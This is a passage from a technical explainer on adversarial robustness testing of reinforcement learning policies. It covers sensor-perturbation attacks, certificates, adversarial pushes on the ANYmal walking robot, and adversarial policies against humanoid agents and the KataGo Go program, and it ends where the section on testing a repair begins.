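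The policy had therefore learned to avoid obstacles even in tasks it had practised only without them. The experiment does not show whether practice with one kind of change helps with another, because all five kinds appeared in the training data. To find out, a developer has to keep whole kinds of change out of training. If the delivery robot practises with delayed commands and dim corridors, for example, the tester could save wet floors for the final test.

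## Training an adversary to disturb sensors, commands and forces

A fixed suite contains only disturbances that someone chose in advance. The delivery robot might cope with every scanner error in the suite and still crash when the errors come in an unlucky order, for example when the wall appears 5 cm too far away just as the robot turns into a doorway. Testers cannot list every order. If the scanner takes ten readings a second and each can be wrong in just two ways, a ten-second approach allows $2^{100}$ sequences. Testers can instead train an adversary, a second policy that earns reward when the first one does badly, and let it find harmful sequences by trial and error.

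### Why finding the strongest disturbance is a reinforcement learning problem

The usual model for disturbed sensors is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It adds to the ordinary model a set $B(s)$ of readings that the adversary may show the policy when the true state is $s$. For the delivery robot, $B(s)$ might contain every scan within 5 cm of the correct one. Each step then goes as follows:

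1. The adversary looks at the true state $s$ and picks a false reading $\hat s$ from $B(s)$.
2. The policy receives only $\hat s$ and picks an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \hat s)$.
3. The world moves to a new state $s'$, which depends on the true state $s$ and the action.
4. The policy earns its reward, and the adversary earns the negative of that reward.

Now suppose that the tester fixes the policy. For the adversary, the policy and the world together form a single environment. Its action is the false reading, and the next state follows with probability

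$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the strongest adversary. The lowest expected return that an adversary can force from state $s$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

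In a small problem, the tester can solve this equation exactly by starting from any guess for $V$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The argument applies to a policy without memory. If the policy has memory, the adversary's state must include the contents of that memory.

Because of the term $V(s')$, a strong adversary has to plan ahead. Suppose the robot is approaching a doorway, and a false reading can make it either brake or drift sideways. Braking loses 5 points immediately but leaves the robot lined up with the doorway, and it then earns 40. Drifting loses nothing at first. If the false readings then stop, the robot straightens up and earns 38, but if they continue, it hits the door frame and ends with −60. An adversary that considers only the next reward makes the robot brake, for a return of 35, while one that plans ahead makes it drift and continues the false readings, for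 a return of −60.

A policy can have this weakness even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the optimal policy for a small grid with a goal and several traps, and stored its action for each cell in a table. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one cell sent the agent into a trap again and again, although the agent easily reached the goal without interference. Under the same attack, a policy that remembered past observations and was computed for this particular adversary earned almost the full reward.

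The same reasoning covers an adversary that changes commands or pushes the robot. The tester only has to redefine what the adversary's actions do.

### Four kinds of attack

**Random noise** is the simplest attack. The tester adds errors drawn from the allowed range and needs no knowledge of the policy. Since nothing guides the errors, they form a harmful sequence only by chance.

**Robust SARSA** looks for readings that lead to bad actions. Earlier attacks did this with the critic left over from training, which often works poorly. The critic in PPO scores states and not actions, so minimising its score finds a reading that describes a bad situation. The attacker needs a reading that causes a bad action in the real situation. A scan that shows the delivery robot wedged against a wall would get a low score, but the policy's response to it, such as backing up slowly, might do no harm in an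 open corridor. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues therefore trains a new network for the attack:

1. Run the finished policy and record its states, actions and rewards.
2. Train a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.
3. Penalise the network when a tiny change in the action causes a large change in its prediction, because such jumps would mislead the search.
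4. At each step of the attack, search within the budget for a reading $\hat s$ that makes $Q(s, \pi(\hat s))$ low.

The last step needs the policy's gradients, which describe how each input affects the action. The method also doesn't account for later disturbances, because $Q$ predicts what happens if they stop after the current step. In the doorway example, the method chooses braking, with a value of 35, over drifting, with a value of 38.

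Later papers call the attack in the 2021 paper **SA-RL**. It solves the adversary's decision problem directly. The adversary's neural network receives the true state and outputs an error for every reading. The software clips the errors to the budget, the policy acts on the altered readings, and PPO or a similar algorithm trains the adversary's network on the negative of the policy's reward. The attacker needs the true state, the reward and a simulator in which to run the policy many times, but not the policy's gradients. Training is difficult when there are many readings, because the network must learn an error for each. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 111 readings.

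**PA-AD** reduces the number of values the adversary's network must output. The network learns which action would do the most harm in each state (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*). A separate gradient calculation then looks for a sensor reading within the budget that moves the policy towards that action. For Ant, the network outputs eight motor commands instead of 111 sensor errors. The attack needs the policy's gradients as well as many runs, and it can fall short when no allowed reading leads to the chosen action.

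| Attack | What it learns | Access it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing | The policy's inputs | Finds harmful sequences only by luck |
| Robust SARSA | The value of each action | Recorded runs, policy gradients | Ignores later disturbances |
| SA-RL | An error for every reading | True states, rewards, many runs | Hard to train with many readings |
| PA-AD | The most harmful action | The same as SA-RL, plus policy gradients | The action may be out of reach |

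The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues compares several attacks on PPO policies for four simulated robots. All attacks on a given robot had the same budget. These are average returns over 50 rollouts:

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Critic-based | Robust SARSA | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
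| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 489 | −660 |

Under random noise, the HalfCheetah policy kept 77% of its return, but Robust SARSA made the robot more or less stop and SA-RL made it run backwards. Testing with random noise alone would have missed both failures. The comparison somewhat favours these two attacks, because the researchers tried several settings for each and reported the most damaging result.

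### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

The return under any one adversary $\nu$ within the budget can never be below the worst-case return:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi;\varepsilon) \;\le\; J(\pi, \nu) \quad \text{for every } \nu \in \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon).$$

A successful attack therefore proves a weakness, while a failed one gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return. For HalfCheetah, the return under random noise was such a bound, but it was 6,146 points above the return under SA-RL's attack on the same policy.

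The tester estimates $J(\pi,\nu)$ from a limited number of rollouts. When the tester compares hundreds of adversaries, the lowest average is probably due partly to chance. The tester should therefore run that adversary again on fresh rollouts and report the new average.

To show that a policy is safe within a budget, the tester needs a lower bound, which a certificate can provide. The software computes the certificate by feeding the whole range of allowed readings through the network and working out the range of possible outputs, layer by layer.

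Such ranges are correct but often too wide. Suppose a network receives the robot's sideways offset $x$, and the budget allows any reading from −1 to 1. One unit outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive, another outputs $-x$ when $x$ is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs to set how hard the robot brakes. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation puts their sum between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two units are never active together. Such errors can build up over many layers. Convex relaxation methods account for some of the dependencies between units' outputs, which gives tighter ranges but takes more computation.

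A policy that fails certification may be fragile, or the calculation may be too loose to prove that it is robust. In tests on the Atari game Pong, a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of 1/255 in each pixel's brightness and measured the share of actions that the calculation could prove would stay the same. The share was zero both for an ordinary DQN policy and for one trained to resist gradient-based attacks. Such an attack cut the ordinary policy's score from 21 to −21 but left the other policy's score at 21, the maximum.

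Turning certified actions into a guaranteed return is harder still. If the software certifies every action in a rollout, the attack cannot change that rollout. But a single uncertified action could lead to states the rollout never visited, where the tester has no certificates. With two possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps, there are more than a million branches to check. The delivery robot's wheel speeds can take any value in a range, so it would have infinitely many branches.

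A general formula avoids the branches but gives a very loose bound. It limits the loss of return by how much the disturbances can change the policy's choice of action:

$$J(\pi) - J_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D(s)\right].$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, and the average is over the states the policy visits without an attack. $D(s)$ is the largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the action probabilities for the true reading and for any allowed reading. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) gives this version, which corrects a small error in the constant of the 2020 paper.

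With the common choice $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$. Discounted returns lie between $-100\,R_{\max}$ and $100\,R_{\max}$, so the loss is at most $200\,R_{\max}$ even without the bound. The bound therefore adds information only if the average of $D(s)$ is below 0.01. For a policy that always picks the same action in the same state, $D(s)$ is 1 if any allowed reading changes that action, even slightly. The formula has been more useful as a guide to training, where developers penalise policies for large values of $D(s)$.

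The range calculations are practical for small networks. In the adversarial importance sampling paper by Andam and colleagues, they took 0.6 of the 2.19 hours needed to train one robust policy with two layers of 64 units. A useful guarantee about the whole return takes more computation because of the branching.

### An evaluation with 2,328 attackers

Without a tight lower bound, confidence in a policy depends on how hard the testers tried to break it. In their September 2026 paper on regularization, Andam and colleagues compared eight training methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers: 432 with Robust SARSA, 600 with SA-RL and 1,296 with PA-AD. They cite counts of 30, 50 or 216 attackers in earlier work.

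The new total of 2,328 comes from running 776 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, with three random seeds each. One sweep for one method and robot took about 1,382 CPU-hours, and the full comparison took about 33,000. These figures exclude the further attacks that the researchers ran while choosing which policies to report.

The table gives some of the policies' returns under the strongest attacker of each type. SA-Reg penalises a policy when small changes in its readings change its actions. WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate worst-case returns and favours actions with high estimates. RaC-SA and RaC-Mono adjust the weight on robustness during training. The last row comes from the companion paper on importance sampling and is for PA-ATLA, which trains a policy against a PA-AD adversary.

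| Robot and method | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 | 4,397 | 4,469 | 4,458 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4,818 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d, WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| Walker2d, SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |
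| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |

On HalfCheetah, the return of the policy trained with WocaR-RL, a method designed for robustness, falls from 5,666 to −89. The original method includes a version of the SA-Reg penalty, which Andam and colleagues removed to measure each ingredient separately, so this result does not refute the original. With SA-Reg added, the worst return was 4,397.

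No single type of attack is enough. A tester who attacked the PA-ATLA policy only with SA-RL would have reported a return of 4,701, but Robust SARSA cut the return to 1,624. Across eight methods and three robots, Robust SARSA did the most damage in 13 of the 24 cases, SA-RL in eight and PA-AD in three, although some of the differences are tiny. Robust SARSA used the fewest attackers and took the least computing time, so testers with limited resources could reasonably start with it.

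The attack also has to be tuned separately for each new policy. In the companion paper, Andam and colleagues attacked six kinds of robust policy with 432 PA-AD attackers each and found little overlap between the most damaging 5% of settings for each policy. A tester who reuses the settings that broke the last policy may therefore conclude that a new policy is robust when the attack was badly tuned. Trying a few random settings did not replace the full search either. For Robust SARSA, up to 56 random settings never produced a stronger attack than the full grid did, though they came closer as the number grew.

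Averaging a policy's return over many attackers can hide severe failures. In a test of five policies against 432 attackers, the policy that ranked first by both mean and median return was one whose return some attackers reduced to almost nothing. Another policy had no such collapses. The minimum return shows this difference, as does the average return over the most damaging few per cent of attackers.

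The way the researchers chose their policies makes the training methods look better than they are. For each method, they trained policies with many settings and kept those with good nominal returns. They then dropped the ones that did badly against 40 Robust SARSA attackers, ran the full set of attacks on the rest, and reported the policy that did best. A developer who trains one policy with the same method should expect a worse result.

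Choosing the policy with the highest score under attack can also exaggerate its robustness. Suppose that five policies all have a true worst-case return of 2,000, and the strongest attackers found against them reduce their returns to 2,100, 2,300, 2,600, 3,100 and 3,900. The researcher reports 3,900 for the chosen policy, but that return is highest only because the search for an attacker worked worst against it. Training new attackers against the chosen policy, with new seeds and settings, would reduce this error. Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared methods more fairly by training 21 policies with each method, attacking all of them and reporting the one with median robustness.

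This selection makes WocaR-RL's collapse more striking, since the policy that fell to −89 was the best of those tested against the full set of attacks. The initial filtering by nominal return may still have removed slower policies that would have resisted the attacks better.

Andam and colleagues ran each attacker for 1,000 rollouts and reported the interquartile mean, which also hides some failures because it drops the lowest and highest quarters of the returns. If an attack made the robot fall in 20% of rollouts and did nothing in the rest, the reported figure would barely change. Safety results should also include the share of rollouts that end in failure.

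### Making a walking robot fall

The perturbation limits in that evaluation follow earlier papers, so the results are comparable, but real sensors may not have errors of that size. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, based their limits on experience with real robots. They attacked a reinforcement learning policy that one team had used to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. The policy was known for coping with rough ground and rarely failed in the field.

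Their adversary could disturb three things:

| Channel | Largest disturbance |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning |
| Estimate of the robot's orientation | 3° in roll, pitch or yaw |
| Force on each foot | 15 N in each direction |

The 3° limit matches motion-capture measurements, which showed that the robot's own estimate of its orientation was wrong by almost 3° at times, even on flat indoor ground. Shi and colleagues did not disturb the joint sensors because those sensors' errors are negligible. They also let each disturbance change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. Without such restrictions, adversaries tend to flip between the two extremes, which real sensor errors don't do. An extra term in the adversary's training also encouraged smooth outputs.

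The adversary's reward had to differ from the one in SA-RL. When Shi and colleagues reversed the policy's reward, the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly but not to make it fall, because a fall ends the rollout and the adversary can then gain nothing more from the policy's penalties. They instead penalised the adversary for every step that the robot stayed up, and gave it small rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its joints. With this reward, the adversary learned to topple the robot. For any policy whose reward measures more than success, an attack that minimises return may miss the failures that the tester cares about most.

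In simulation, no adversary that could disturb only the sensors, only the commands or only the forces could make the robot fall, but an adversary that could disturb any two of them could. A test suite that applies one kind of disturbance at a time would have missed these failures. An adversary given information about the terrain also learned to steer the robot to the edge of a staircase before toppling it.

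Shi and colleagues then tried the attack on the real robot. They could not reproduce the foot forces reliably, so they used only false orientation estimates and changing commands. On flat ground, orientation errors of up to 3° made the robot lose its balance in both the simulator and the laboratory. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, it stayed up in both. This does not prove that 2° is safe, because the adversary had learned its strategy with the 3° limit. One trained with a 2° limit might have found a different strategy that made the robot fall.

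To compare the adversary with standard push tests, they used a much simpler walking policy that receives no information about the terrain. The robot walked forwards at 0.4 m/s while forces of up to 100 N in each horizontal direction pushed its body. The standard tests used constant random pushes, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and short impacts of 0.2 seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the trained adversary caused a fall every time under the same force limits.

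People did only slightly better than the standard tests. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the same simulated robot, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and some of the commands. Three succeeded, and the robot stayed up against them for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.38 seconds against a trained adversary that could change its output only five times a second.

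Shi and colleagues also trained a version of the simple policy with random pushes mainly from the front and back, which left it weak against pushes from the side. The first adversary learned to topple the robot by pushing it to one side. After further training with that adversary, the policy resisted those pushes, but a second adversary found that it was still weak on the other side. A second round of training made it much stronger in both directions. Rerunning the first adversary after the first round would have missed the weakness on the other side.

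Shi and colleagues also repaired the competition policy, by using an adversary's disturbances instead of random ones in 5% of its training. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and the robot's ability to follow commands hardly changed. The repaired policy is harder to break, but as before, the failed attack gives only an upper bound on its robustness.

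Controllers that don't use reinforcement learning can also have these weaknesses. The same method toppled a different simulated robot run by a model predictive controller, which plans the robot's movements from explicit equations.

### Signs of a weak attack

An attack's results sometimes show that its search went wrong. A larger budget includes every disturbance that a smaller one allows, so the worst-case return cannot rise as the budget grows, and it should usually fall. In the companion paper by Andam and colleagues, Robust SARSA cut the SA-Reg policy's return on Walker2d to 803, 410 and 107 at budgets of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1.

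A HalfCheetah policy trained with another method, Radial, behaved very differently. Its return was 4,054 without an attack and 4,035, 4,036 and 4,028 as the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.15. The policy may be insensitive to its readings, which the agreement of all three types of attack supports, but the attacks may also have all failed for the same reason. A tester can investigate by raising the budget until the readings carry almost no information. A policy that needs its sensors must then do badly. If the policy still does well, either the attack is faulty or the policy hardly uses those readings.

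A trained attack should also do at least as much damage as random noise. In the 2021 results above, the critic-based attack did less damage than noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so those results reflect the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the policies. Trained attacks can be checked against each other in the same way. A perfectly trained SA-RL adversary would do at least as much damage as Robust SARSA, because it can choose from the same false readings. If Robust SARSA clearly does more damage, the SA-RL training has not found the strongest attack.

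*RoAd-RL*, a benchmark by Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), uses gradient-based attacks rather than trained adversaries. It reports the average return over a range of attack budgets as a fraction of the return without an attack, so 1.0 means no loss. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, an attack that takes one gradient step reduced a DQN policy's score to 0.793, while one that takes ten smaller steps reduced it only to 0.848. Mohan and colleagues conclude that a single step is enough to push the policy into bad decisions. The result could also be a warning sign that the ten-step attack was badly tuned, or that both attacks made the policy's choices look worse at each step without aiming to reduce the final return.

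A PPO policy on the same task scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, meaning it did better than without it. The researchers rightly decline to call this robustness, since the policy was so poor to begin with that random changes could help. On a simulated highway, another PPO policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack. It also scored 1.000 with every defence switched on, including two that distorted the readings so much that a different policy lost most of its return. The PPO policy probably takes the same actions whatever it observes, though the software might also have failed to pass it the altered readings. Logging the readings and actions for a few rollouts would show which explanation is correct.

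Errors in shared software can weaken many evaluations at once. Andam and colleagues found a mistake in the original SA-Reg code, in the search for the most disruptive reading. The search starts at the true reading, where the gradient is zero, so it needs added noise to move. The code made the noise far too small, so the search hardly moved early in training. Later projects built on the same code and inherited the mistake. A tester can catch this kind of fault by measuring how far the disturbed readings move from the true ones.

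The most direct way to check an adversary is to try it on a policy with a known weakness, such as the walking policy trained without sideways pushes. If the adversary fails to topple that policy, then another policy's survival against it is no reason to trust that policy.

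## Training an opponent, repairing the policy and testing again

The adversaries described so far changed a policy's readings or commands, or pushed the robot. A passer-by in the delivery robot's corridor can't change its scanner data directly, but can stand or move in odd ways that the policy handles badly even though the scanner reports them correctly. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to cause such failures through ordinary actions. Researchers call the policy under test the victim.

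### Winning by confusing the victim

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method with simulated humanoid robots. The tester stops training the victim and trains an opponent to beat it. As with the sensor attacks, the fixed policy becomes part of the adversary's environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the opponent. The opponent has to play the victim many times but doesn't need access to the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues used PPO and rewarded the opponent only for winning.

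Other researchers had trained the victims by reinforcement learning, in self-play against older versions of their opponents. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversary won 86% after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

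A high win rate alone doesn't show that the victim is fragile, because a very good blocker would also win often. Gleave and colleagues therefore replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value and ran the same opponents again:

| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
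| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

Hiding a normal blocker from the runner makes the runner perform worse, as one would expect, but hiding the adversary makes it almost unbeatable. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it.

An unfamiliar opponent was not enough to cause the falls. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the victims' networks during play against a normal opponent. Under this model, activity against the adversary was the least probable, but activity against a random opponent was only slightly more probable, even though random opponents hardly ever won this game. Unusual activity therefore indicates that the victim is in unfamiliar conditions, but the experiment with the hidden blocker is better evidence of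 why it fails.

The method worked less well in a sumo game, where the adversary loses if it falls. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, which made one victim fall in 88% of games, but it beat two other victims less often than normal opponents did. The method did even worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these robots are harder to confuse because they observe fewer numbers describing the opponent's joints (15 instead of 24), but four legs also make a robot harder to topple.

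The researchers then tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to beat a normal blocker. Training against both preserved more of that ability, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries trained against the repaired runners won at least as often as the first one had. They now won by lying in the runner's path and tripping it, so the repair may have removed the original confusion while leaving the runner easy to beat. As with the four-legged robot pushed from the side, rerunning only the first adversary would not have revealed this weakness.

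### An attack on a superhuman Go program

The humanoid policies were not especially skilled, which might explain why they were so easy to beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a far stronger policy, KataGo, then the best publicly available program for the board game Go.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group. When the opponent fills the last empty point next to a group, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

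KataGo learned by playing against itself, using reinforcement learning. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits per move, and each visit adds one position to the tree. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

The adversary also used a neural network and a tree search, with two changes:

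1. It trained only on its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo, so it learned to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When its search reached a position where KataGo would move, it asked KataGo's network for the move. An ordinary search would have assumed that the opponent plays like the searcher.

For the second change, the attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position but doesn't need to see its weights. To save computing time, the adversary's search normally assumed that KataGo played straight from its network without searching ahead. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved, and then against KataGo with gradually more search.

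The first successful adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo had trained on, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, passed while its network predicted an easy win. The adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games this way.

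Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could not pass while useful moves remained, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch also created a new weakness, because it forced KataGo to move and lose its stones in some positions where neither player should move. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, although it lost to the unpatched program.

Training again from the start against the patched version produced a much more serious attack. It usually unfolds like this:

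1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring. The adversary captures the ring and wins.

In one game that an expert analysed, the adversary began to surround the ring at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move just before move 189. A person who had played Go for a few months might have found that move. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

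KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would return to where it started, so the network may count the same empty points several times and rate the group as very safe. In experiments, changing one or two stones to break a ring drastically changed the evaluation in many versions of KataGo, even though the position was otherwise practically the same, which supports a link with the ring shape.

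More search made the attack less effective but did not stop it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because each comes from 50 games. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and let it search each one with a billion visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

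The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it earned a beginner's rating. Its search modeled these human opponents as if they played like KataGo, which put it at a disadvantage, but a program that could beat KataGo through general skill would not lose to novices.

Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the research team, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each was set to 100,000 visits. Other people have since reproduced the attack against several programs.

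The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. A tester who judged Leela Zero by that 6.1% win rate would have badly underestimated a weakness that a person could exploit after adapting the attack.

### Three ways to repair a Go program

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by a single Nvidia V100 processor), and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

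Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences.

The December 2023 version of KataGo had trained for a year on hand-built ring positions, but one new adversary still beat it with a different ring. Another exploited an unrelated weakness: KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from taking stones back in time. As a result, one of the adversary's lost groups survives.

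Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other attack's fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary from 2023 for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to make a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

Over nine rounds, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against that adversary at 256 visits, and the final version beat all the earlier adversaries. The adversary trained against this final version still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

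Every adversary in the series attacked a ring of stones. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a person who knew how to defend against one of these attacks could defend against them all. KataGo learned from its training examples to handle particular rings, but not how to defend against the attack in general.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the mistake. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, but after further training the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

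The new network also made the same kind of mistake on an 11-by-11 board. It gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a position that was won for Black. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. The mistake can therefore occur without a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only itself may rarely meet rings under attack, but they did not test this by training a strong program another way. They also cite a network called ResTNet, which combines the two designs and is more robust to ring positions, though still vulnerable.

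The table compares the attacks. The last column shows the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier adversary it started from, divided by the computing used to train the victim.

| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Relative computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
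| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
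| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the version published at the AAAI conference in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the defences withstands adaptive attacks, which are trained against the policy under test with its defences in place.

### Measuring robustness by the cost of an attack

A defence that an attacker can eventually beat may still be worth having if it makes the attack expensive. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness, and one of them measures this cost. For a policy $\pi$ and a share of games $p$, it is

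$$C_p(\pi) = \min\left\{\text{training compute of } \nu : \nu \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games}\right\}.$$

$C_p$ is a minimum over every way of training an adversary $\nu$ that uses no more computing per move than $\pi$. Nobody can try them all, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound on $C_p$. For $p = 0.5$, $C_p$ can never exceed the resources needed to train $\pi$, because an attacker could repeat that training and win half the games.

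By this measure, the known attacks did come to need more compute. The original adversary was winning 65% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits after about 750 GPU-days. The attacker that won 75% against the May 2024 version took 3,671 GPU-days in total, and the one that won 59% against the version after nine rounds took 7,337. The upper bound on $C_{0.5}$ therefore rose about fivefold for the May 2024 version and tenfold for the version after nine rounds. The true value may have risen by less, since a better search might find attacks that need less compute.

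The figures also depend on whether the tester counts the adversary's earlier training. The attack on the May 2024 version used 9% as much computing as its victim's training, but only 0.7% if the attacker already had the 2023 adversary that it started from. The figure for the vision transformer is 467% mostly because that program had so little training. It falls to 73% if the tester counts only the attack's further training.

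A single training run gives only a rough estimate of the compute needed to train an adversary. Adapting the 2023 adversary took 1,098 GPU-days against the December 2023 version of KataGo, but only 293 against the May 2024 version, which had more training on ring positions. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the first run.

The nine rounds helped most when KataGo searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues trained two separate attackers that had never played the intermediate versions. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits, and their training had stopped making progress. This is a real improvement over the original KataGo, which lost almost every game at 4,096 visits. It doesn't rule out a successful attack by an outsider, because the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred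 GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

The other two definitions capture weaknesses that measuring the compute needed to train an attacker would miss. A policy is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer, could not consistently do much better than the policy. All the defended programs fail this test, because an amateur could avoid the losing moves almost every time. Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a policy's results against an attacker improve as the policy searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the policy improves against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. Every defended program needed more additional search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat its own copy.

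### How to test a repair

Suppose that the delivery robot's developers retrain it to cope with commands that arrive 300 milliseconds late. The Go and humanoid experiments suggest the following procedure for the testers:

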